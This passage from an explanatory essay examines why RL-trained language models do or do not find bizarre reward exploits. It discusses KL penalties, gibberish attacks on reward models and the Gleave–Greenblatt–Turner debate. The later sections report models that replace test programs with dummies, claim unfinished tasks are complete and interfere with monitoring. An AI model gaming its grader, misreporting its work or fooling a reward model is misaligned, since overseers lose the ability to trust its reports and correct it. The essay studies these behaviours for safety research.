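*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion, that the abilities of trained models "remain bounded" by those of their base models. It suggests this may be because exploration is too weak for the vast space of possible texts, or because the models lack the repeated interaction with an environment that would give them new experience. Game agents get plenty of this interaction.

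Later work shows that the boundary can move. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training gets stuck on problems the model never solves, because there are no correct attempts to reinforce. A curriculum can get around this, much as the attackers in Go trained against early versions of KataGo before facing the full-strength one. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial environment of rewriting rules, where they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. They found that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new strategies.

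Box surfing also combined skills that the seekers already had, and a language model could presumably reach an unfamiliar exploit the same way. But because a language model's skills are mostly things that people do with text, a new combination of them might surprise its designers and still be readable at every step.

These studies all count correct answers, so they show how close reinforcement learning tends to stay to its starting policy but don't directly measure which exploits it can reach. A flawed judge may be much easier to satisfy than a maths problem is to solve.

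### Slopes and discrete tokens

Motor commands lie on a scale, so rewards for slightly stronger pushes can carry a robot towards a fault it has never triggered, as with the imaginary running robot. Tokens have no such order, so a token has no neighbours that automatically become more likely along with it, and swapping a single token can turn a good sentence into nonsense. Getting from a sensible answer to a high-scoring string of nonsense in small steps would mean passing through many low-scoring answers that are partly nonsense.

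This explanation is weaker than it looks. Go moves and Atari controls are also discrete, yet agents in both have found very odd exploits, including the ring attack and the Road Runner agent's corner. The rewards were not especially smooth either, since the Go attacker scored only by winning. Although a language model's tokens are discrete, its probabilities are continuous, so training can make a strange answer 1% more common, then another 1%, as long as the answer appears at all and scores above average.

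The type of grader probably matters more than the type of action. A judge that answers only yes or no gives a near miss the same "no" as a complete failure. But a reward model gives every answer a numerical score, so slightly more effective nonsense can score slightly higher.

### Exploration noise and sample size

Control agents usually explore by adding noise to every movement, so they try pushes in all directions during a run. A language model explores by sampling each token from its own predictions, which put most of the probability on a few sensible choices.

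In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for 133-token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. Their best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. That is an average of roughly 1 in 24,000 per token and about 1 in $10^{582}$ for the whole string, so sampling from Llama 2-chat would almost certainly never produce it.

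But a policy doesn't have to produce one particular string if many others would also work. A language model that has just produced 20 random characters is also much more likely to produce another. The probability of writing *some* gibberish is therefore far higher than the figure for one string.

Adding noise alone may not make a language model's behaviour more varied. Wu and colleagues found that during training, some models became less certain about each token and varied their wording, but their final answers became more alike.

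Sample size explains some failures to find exploits, such as the short runs without planted junk answers. However, the attackers in the simulated wrestling needed only 20 million time steps to learn their contorted postures, and the model that collapsed into "Thought process:" needed far fewer responses than that. Commercial runs are presumably much larger than academic ones, yet the exploits companies have reported from them are still mostly readable. A larger sample seems to uncover more nearby exploits but not necessarily distant ones.

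### The KL penalty

Developers of language models often add a charge for moving away from the starting policy. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is its probability now. The result is in nats, a unit in which one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Training then maximises

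$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

and a larger $\beta$ makes the charge heavier.

At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for every response, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the starting policy with each response multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. A response that the starting policy never gives stays at zero.

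Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and always earns a reward of 1, while every ordinary answer earns 0. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.2, the best policy uses the exploit about once in 6,700 responses. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the rate to 2.2%, and halving it again to 0.05 raises it to 99.8%.

If half the ordinary answers also earn a reward of 1, the best policy uses the exploit only about twice in a million responses, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is because ordinary correct answers get the same boost and start out far more common. Without the penalty, all rewarded responses are equally good, so the objective no longer favours the ordinary ones. The result with a penalty gives another reason to expect exploitation mainly on hard problems, though real training may never reach the best policy.

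The penalty is much larger for gibberish than for short junk. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a policy that used their 133-token string 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The small model that Lyu and colleagues trained gave one of their junk answers about once in 9,200 responses. By the same approximation, raising that rate to 1% would put the model about 0.045 nats from where it started, roughly 300 times less. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits the pattern of short, readable exploits.

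In control, penalizing divergence from the starting policy would make little sense. If the running robot's mean command moves by three standard deviations, the divergence is $3^2/2 = 4.5$ nats per action, or 4,500 nats over an episode of 1,000 steps. A penalty strong enough to prevent that would keep the robot from learning to run. Many control algorithms limit how far the policy can move in one update, but they measure this from the policy that collected the latest data, so the policy can move any distance over a whole training run. Staying close to the starting policy is useful only if that policy is good, so the penalty and the pretrained start are one explanation.

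### Where the penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail even when it keeps the divergence close to zero. They write the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and examine how often the error is extremely large. If extreme rewards are common enough under the starting policy, the reward distribution is "heavy-tailed", and a policy can get an enormous average reward by very occasionally producing the responses that earn them.

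For example, suppose the reward exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in a heavy-tailed distribution and $e^{-t}$ in a light-tailed one. A policy that raises this probability to $10/t$ adds around 10 points or more to its average reward in either case.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
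| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises, but with the light tail it stays near 10 nats. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy in the heavy-tailed case scores highly even though its answers are on average no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

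The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. The theorem also can't apply to a judge that gives only 0 or 1. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random token sequences. For one of the models, Starling, they also scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the tests on random sequences was ambiguous.

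When errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, a weak enough penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true quality. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, because earlier experiments found that true quality eventually falls. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed reward models has worked as well as it has.

Experiments without a penalty support this. Lyu and colleagues used no penalty in any of their runs, and their unplanted policies still didn't exploit the judges within 300 steps. Huang and colleagues also turned the penalty off, and their policy learned to write random characters. Removing the penalty was therefore not enough to produce an exploit in the first case, and nobody knows whether it was necessary in the second.

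### One environment or many

A game agent usually trains on only one game, so a fault in the game's software is present in every episode. A language model answers thousands of different questions and may also write code and use other software, so a trick that depends on one faulty program earns a reward only when that program comes up.

Suppose a training batch contains 10,000 responses. A special trick works in one environment, where the policy tries it once in 1,000 responses. A general strategy works everywhere, but the policy tries it only once in 10,000.

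| Number of environments | Rewards for the special trick per batch | Rewards for the general strategy per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |

With 100 environments, the general strategy collects ten times as many rewards even though it started out ten times rarer. Each environment may have its own special trick, but learning one doesn't help with the others.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make such arguments quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader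 rewards and produces that.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, makes the same prediction with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. When the starting frequency of reward-seeking is plotted against the variety in training on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line. The boundary in the table above has the same shape, because the general strategy wins once the number of environments exceeds the ratio of the two starting frequencies.

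If this is right, varied training mostly changes the type of exploit rather than removing exploits. A language model would be less likely to learn the equivalent of a ramp that slips through one wall, and more likely to learn a habit such as checking how its work will be graded. A person can usually read and understand that kind of habit.

The evidence from real models is limited. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run sided more with their grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The replication was a small course project, and the two models' training differed in many ways. A test of the prediction would need to vary the number of environments while holding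 everything else fixed, and neither experiment did this.

The argument also has a gap, because the questions may vary while the grader stays the same. A flaw in the grader is then present on every question, so exploiting the flaw is a general strategy too, whether the answer is flattery, a lone "{" or gibberish.

### A language model that learned to write gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, come closest to testing these explanations, although they were trying to attack reward models. Their method puts a shuffled vocabulary between the policy and the reward model:

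1. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes a response to an ordinary user's question.
2. A fixed table replaces every token with another one chosen at random before training, so that the response becomes nonsense.
3. The reward model scores the nonsense as an answer to the question.
4. GRPO uses the score to update the language model, with no KL penalty.

The target was the top reward model on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the nonsense higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. The researchers trained on 10,000 questions and tested on 100 different ones, with eight responses to each.

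| Text given to the reward model | Average score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Shuffled responses before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Shuffled responses after training | 43.78 | 100% |

Nine of the 800 shuffled responses beat GPT-5's answer before training, and all of them did afterwards. The random tokens show that nonsense in general doesn't fool this reward model, so training had to find particular patterns of nonsense that do. The method also worked on a reward model built on a different language model, Qwen, with a success rate of 92.9%, compared with 1% for random tokens.

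In a variant, the researchers skipped the random table and used a policy whose token numbers stand for different tokens in the reward model's vocabulary. That attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, but only with long responses. Responses cut to 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, far below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048-token responses scored above 30.

These results show that some of the factors proposed as explanations don't always prevent bizarre exploits. The policy found such exploits even though it produced discrete tokens and explored the way language models do. Training on thousands of varied questions didn't prevent them either, because the same reward model graded all the answers. The learning rate and the batch size of 512 responses per step were ordinary.

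Starting from a pretrained model also did not completely prevent the exploit. The policy began with fluent English in its own vocabulary. To produce the repeated fragments that the reward model scored highly, it presumably had to learn to write text that was no longer fluent in either vocabulary.

### An attacker that mostly stayed readable

An earlier attack had a more openly adversarial reward but produced less bizarre text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes Adv-RM, which also starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but leaves the vocabulary alone. The attacker's reward depends on two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second one, $R_2$:

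$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_1 - \lambda R_2,$$

as long as $R_1$ scores the response above the starting policy's average for that question. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the attacker profits mainly from text that the second model considers terrible, provided the target still likes it. When the researchers removed the requirement to satisfy the target, the attack never succeeded by their strict measure.

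The baseline for the attacker was a policy trained only to maximise the target's score, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Human evaluators judged 50 pairs of responses per method, and an attack succeeded if the evaluators disagreed with the target's preference.

| Target reward model | What the attacker learned to write | Attacker's success | Success of overlong ordinary training |
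|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | The question repeated back | 100% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | Long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues class these attacks as readable, which is fair for two of the three. The third is a partial exception because its long text has gibberish in the middle.

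In a separate test with an artificial standard of quality, the attacker succeeded 99% of the time, while an ordinary policy trained for too long succeeded 8% of the time. The ordinary policy's answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Training an attacker took about as much compute as training an ordinary policy, so a larger sample is unlikely to explain the difference. The attacker's reward favored poor answers, whereas the ordinary policy could still raise its score by writing decent ones.

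The two attacks suggest that hostile intent doesn't explain why an exploit is strange. Zhang and colleagues' policy received only the target's score, as in ordinary training, and wrote complete nonsense, while Adv-RM's policy received a reward designed to expose the target's mistakes and wrote mostly readable text. The vocabulary was an obvious difference between them. The published Adv-RM settings don't include a KL coefficient, so it is unclear whether a KL penalty also constrained that policy.

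### The run without the shuffle

Zhang and colleagues don't report a run with the original vocabulary and no KL penalty, or one with the shuffled vocabulary and the penalty. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of shuffling the vocabulary from the effect of removing the penalty.

The shuffle meant that the reward model received gibberish whatever the policy tried, so the policy no longer had to stumble on nonsense by chance. It also took away the reward for good answers. Even a fluent, helpful response turned into nonsense, and the policy could gain only by finding nonsense that scored higher. In an ordinary run, the policy would start with answers that presumably score fairly well, and it could improve them in the usual ways.

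There would still be a strong incentive to abandon readable text, since the trained gibberish scored 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. If an ordinary run without the penalty eventually found text like this, the penalty would be an important part of what keeps language models' output readable. If the run kept producing fluent answers, the pretrained start and the reward for good answers would be enough to keep it readable, at least for a run of that length.

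Even a penalty might not be enough against such a large advantage. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of the gibberish by $e^{263}$ relative to that of an answer as good as GPT-5's. A string of 2,048 random tokens would still be too improbable to matter. But the successful responses were repetitive, and language models readily continue repetition, so the probability of these responses may be much higher. The best policy might then produce almost nothing but gibberish, though ordinary training would still have to find it.

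The other experiments without a penalty don't settle the question, because their judges gave only a yes or a no, and the one that Huang and colleagues used had a fair chance of accepting any nonsense. The reward model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, gives random tokens low scores and a few special patterns extremely high ones. Running the same code without the shuffle, both with and without the penalty, would show whether ordinary training can find those patterns.

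## Must a reward model withstand every input or only those its policy produces?

The reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers judged ordinary text well but was badly wrong about text that an ordinary training run might never produce. Researchers disagree about how much such mistakes matter.

Adam Gleave, who worked on the attacks against KataGo, expects training to exploit a weak reward model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a reward model only has to be right about what its policy currently writes, provided people keep correcting it. Alex Turner thinks the danger comes from agents that want high grades.

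### A helper that sets the reward

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, separates the *main system*, which people want to use, from *helpers*, the networks that train or check it. Whether the main system exploits a helper depends on its ability and incentive to do so. When a helper supplies the reward, the main system is trained to raise the helper's output, so an answer that the helper mistakenly scores highly gets the same reward as a good one.

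The essay rates several uses of helpers, and calls the ratings subjective:

| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge work that is too complex for them | Medium | High | High |
| Provides behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Audits the main system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

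Exploiting a helper doesn't take a clever attacker, because simple gradient descent can do it even if the trained system has no such aim. For example, a Road Runner agent learned to die where its Blocker didn't intervene. The Go results support Gleave's view that even very strong networks stay exploitable. In the essay, solving the problem only requires that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. The essay gives a 20% chance that this happens before AI transforms the world, 45% that it happens afterwards and 35% that it never does.

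### Being right about the current policy

Greenblatt disagreed with the essay in online exchanges with Gleave. In ordinary training with human feedback, people keep comparing new answers from the policy, which should correct the reward model as follows:

1. The policy finds a type of answer that the reward model overrates, and gives it more often.
2. Such answers turn up among the samples that people compare.
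3. People mark them as bad, and retraining lowers their score.
4. The policy changes again, perhaps by finding another mistake, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model only has to be roughly right, on average, about the answers the policy gives before the next round of feedback, so it can remain wrong about nearly all possible text. Its weaknesses therefore mean that training needs more human judgements to reach the same quality. Greenblatt expected larger models to need fewer judgements.

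A quick calculation supports part of this. Suppose people check 100 random answers per round. If an exploit makes up 5% of answers, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.6%. At 1% of answers the chance is 37%, and at one in 9,200, the rate of junk answers from the small untrained policy, it is about 99%. The samples can therefore miss an exploit while it is rare, but they will almost certainly include it before it makes up most of the policy's answers. Missing a rare exploit still matters if it earns an enormous reward or does serious harm.

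Gleave accepted much of this. At worst, Gleave wrote, the policy would move from one exploit to the next without improving, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But the extra data needed might grow exponentially instead of linearly. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that contain any combination of 20 superficial features, such as a confident opening or a long list. Twenty corrections are enough if each one teaches the model to ignore one feature, but about a million are needed if each one teaches it about only one exact combination. Collecting that many would remove most of the benefit of having a reward model, since people could almost grade the policy directly.

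Gleave also argued that reward models fail on outputs close to those of the current policy, where Greenblatt's argument depends on them working. The 2023 essay notes that reward models trained with repeated feedback still gave high scores to gibberish, so developers needed a KL penalty. Greenblatt counts the penalty as part of the normal method. He also thinks such failures are mostly harmless, because a policy that writes nonsense is less useful and even weak models fail this way, so companies have an early commercial reason to fix the problem.

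Some methods have no separate reward model to attack. Greenblatt gave the example of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons. Gleave suspected that this only hides the problem, because the method is derived from the same KL-penalized objective.

### An agent that doesn't want the grade

Turner's argument, from essays in 2022, is about what a trained agent wants. Turner imagines a mother who can choose what her child will care about. If the child cares about whether she thinks it works hard, fooling her is as good as working, and a cleverer child will find better ways to fool her. Fooling her achieves nothing for a child who cares about working hard.

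An AI that searches all possible plans for the one its grader scores highest is like the child who cares about the judgement. Turner calls this search grader optimisation, and was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against such an intelligent agent.

An optimiser tends to pick plans that its grader overrates, and searching more plans increases the overrating. If all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the grader overrates the best-looking of three plans by about 0.8 points on average and the best-looking of a billion by about 6. If the grader makes huge errors on a few plans, as it does on some gibberish, a large search does far worse.

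Turner thinks capable agents don't have to search like this. People usually consider a handful of plans, and their values influence which ones they think of. An AI that values diamonds could predict that tricking itself about diamonds would produce few real ones, so it would have no reason to look for a way to do it. Its values wouldn't have to be perfect either, just as a student who cares slightly more about grades than about learning still studies for the exam.

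Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that giving an agent the right values is hard for much the same reasons as building a good grader. If people reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them as competently as it would have pursued diamonds. Shah also pointed out that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. Considering only three plans doesn't protect against bad plans if the process that generated the three already favoured them.

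AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a related objection. A programmer's idea of a diamond can differ from the agent's as well as from the grader's. When an agent that values the wrong thing finds a strange way to make "diamonds", the programmer would see an exploit, but the agent isn't fooling itself.

Turner's argument, which concerns what kind of agent training produces, is compatible with Gleave's because Turner explicitly leaves out grades that people give during training. A policy gradient reinforces whatever scores well, regardless of the agent's goals, so training may exploit a reward model even if Turner is right. The language model that learned to answer only "Thought process:" could have learned this without any goal involving its judge.

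### How far training moves between corrections

Greenblatt's position depends on corrections arriving before the policy has moved far. Two results support it. Reward predictors trained only at the beginning failed once the policy moved beyond the early clips, and predictors did better when they were given fresh comparisons. Retraining world models on an improved policy's attempts also worked. The attacks on KataGo are a poor test of this position because the victim was frozen.

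The judges that accepted junk answers show that a reward model may need frequent correction. Lyu and colleagues measured six judges on the policy's own answers, and their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, was between 93% and 99%, so any of them would seem reliable for the current policy. Yet policies exploited several of them. They exploited the fine-tuned verifier more often than the original, even though fine-tuning had raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. Predicting that the less accurate judges would be exploited did worse than chance.

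Average accuracy is misleading here. A judge can be wrong about a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and still look excellent, but training will make those answers more common. This favours Gleave's view, though the researchers planted the junk and did not correct the judges. In one run, exploitation began at step 40, after about 10,000 responses. New human judgements every 100 steps would have revealed it, but too late to prevent it.

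When Lyu and colleagues blocked one junk pattern to simulate a patched judge, the policy exploited a different pattern in all four runs. A fixed rule that blocks one string is cruder than retraining on human judgements, which might teach a judge to reject empty answers in general. Some of the patterns that replaced a first exploit had an exposure at the start that was too low to predict that the policy would exploit them. Checking the judge once before training would have missed these patterns, so corrections have to continue during training.

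*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) is the most direct test of repeated correction. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates the feedback, and alternated between retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. Exploitation tended to decrease each round as the reward model came closer to the true preferences, as Greenblatt predicted. But the improvements got smaller over time, and policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early exploitation.

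Under GRPO, for example, a policy that answered everything with "{" could get stuck if someone then fixed the judge. All its answers would score zero, so the scores would not push it back towards real answers.

Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable in the AlpacaFarm experiments, although it limited how far training could go. In 2023, Gleave had proposed a similar approach in which developers periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and continue with the updated reward model. The reward model would then only have to avoid repeating its earlier mistakes. If the policies trained before and after the update behaved very differently, that would also be a warning sign that one had found an exploit. Gleave suggested measuring how much these resets slow training, to estimate the effect of poor robustness.

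*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that a reward model became more robust when its attackers' answers were added to its training data, and that later training on it was more stable and produced better policies. This supports Gleave's concern with worst-case inputs, but Greenblatt could describe the same result as getting more out of each human judgement.

Larger models alone may not solve the problem. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) found that language models became clearly more robust with size when trained on attacks, but improved little when trained only on ordinary data. However, these experiments measured resistance to deliberate attacks, while Greenblatt's prediction was about how many human judgements training needs.

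The gibberish that scored above GPT-5's answers is evidence for both sides. The size of the error supports Gleave's position. But the policy reached it with a shuffled vocabulary and no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary policy would reach a similar error between corrections.

### Exploits that fool people too

The cycle of correction fails if people approve of the exploit. Greenblatt said from the beginning that the method needs people who aren't fooled by whatever the policy shows them, even if the reward model is. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a simple example of people being fooled.

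Fresh human feedback should therefore work best against the strangest exploits. A reader won't mistake a page of random characters for a good answer, but may well believe a false claim that a task is finished.

*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, from December 2025, explains that developers need an automatic reward because human evaluation of every training episode is impractical. Gleave expected this problem to get worse when companies want models to do things that no human can do. Human demonstrations can't teach such skills, so the models would need much longer reinforcement learning, and people might be unable to give feedback fast enough or judge the results at all. Greenblatt thought that training for a long time against a reward model without new human data was probably hopeless, but that developers could easily avoid this by collecting new data during training.

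If people can't judge the work, they need AI helpers, which a policy may be able to exploit too. As a partial solution, Gleave suggested training a helper to predict what a person would say, including "I don't know" for anything unfamiliar. Recognising an exploit as unfamiliar may be easier than judging it correctly, though Gleave noted that detecting adversarial examples was far from solved.

Greenblatt has since described a problem of this kind in released models. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) reports that models often oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and cheated on very hard tasks without making this clear. It is based mainly on Greenblatt's own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, on tasks that were unusually long or hard to check.

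Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but not reliably. The reviewer sometimes believed a write-up that claimed an unfinished task was complete, occasionally even when it had been told to look for that exact form of cheating. Runs that cheated could also look better than runs that made more progress. A reward based on such reviews would reinforce the more convincing write-up.

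Greenblatt blames the behaviour mainly on poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning, but can't observe that training directly. This explanation is consistent with the 2023 position, which already required feedback that the policy can't exploit, but it suggests that training often doesn't meet that requirement in practice. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much rarer within a year on comparable tasks, but thought similar problems would very likely persist where even human experts disagree about the quality of the work.

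### What the trained model is after

Whether exploits are harmless depends partly on what a model learns from being rewarded for them. Gleave at first worried mainly that rewarding bad behaviour might create a part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or teach it to avoid detection. Greenblatt saw no reason to expect this from briefly exploiting a reward model. After further discussion, Gleave no longer considered the point central and thought it could go either way.

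Experiments since then have mostly studied cheating on programming tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov, mentored by Greenblatt, trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, in a variety of environments where cheating was possible. They designed one environment so that no single trick would work on every problem, but both models found one that did, which was to replace the programs that run the tests with dummies that always report success.

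Both models also cheated more in environments they hadn't trained in. Their scores stayed near zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour, including sabotage and helping malicious users, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitoring system, as it had before training. The researchers then took a model that had learned to cheat, told it never to do so, and continued training it. Its cheating dropped briefly and then returned, again without wider misbehaviour. These results favour Greenblatt's view that exploits are mostly harmless.

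They also partly support Turner, because the models seemed to have learned a collection of tricks more than a general drive for reward. In unfamiliar environments, they often tried one exploit and gave up, or never looked at the file that showed how to score. But GPT-OSS frequently wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and both models pursued reward more often after training than before, so the difference between learning tricks and learning a general drive is one of degree.

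In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, so reward did not become its goal. Their own result points the other way, since later versions of o3 sided more with whatever they believed the grader wanted. If more training of this kind makes models care about grades, they become more like the agents Turner warned against, even though nobody designed them that way.

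Other experiments found more harm. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models that learned to cheat in the company's programming environments later misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, these models cheated consistently, but only some models and runs showed wider misbehaviour. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models fine-tuned on examples of fairly harmless cheating became more willing to cheat in ways that required serious harm and evading oversight. That experiment trained models by imitation, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

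Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the results may differ partly because Anthropic and the UK institute first trained their models on documents describing the possible cheats, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov let their models discover the cheats. The documents may have taught the models to treat cheating as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. If so, an experiment without such documents may still not represent commercial training, because recent models have probably been trained on internet text about reward hacking.
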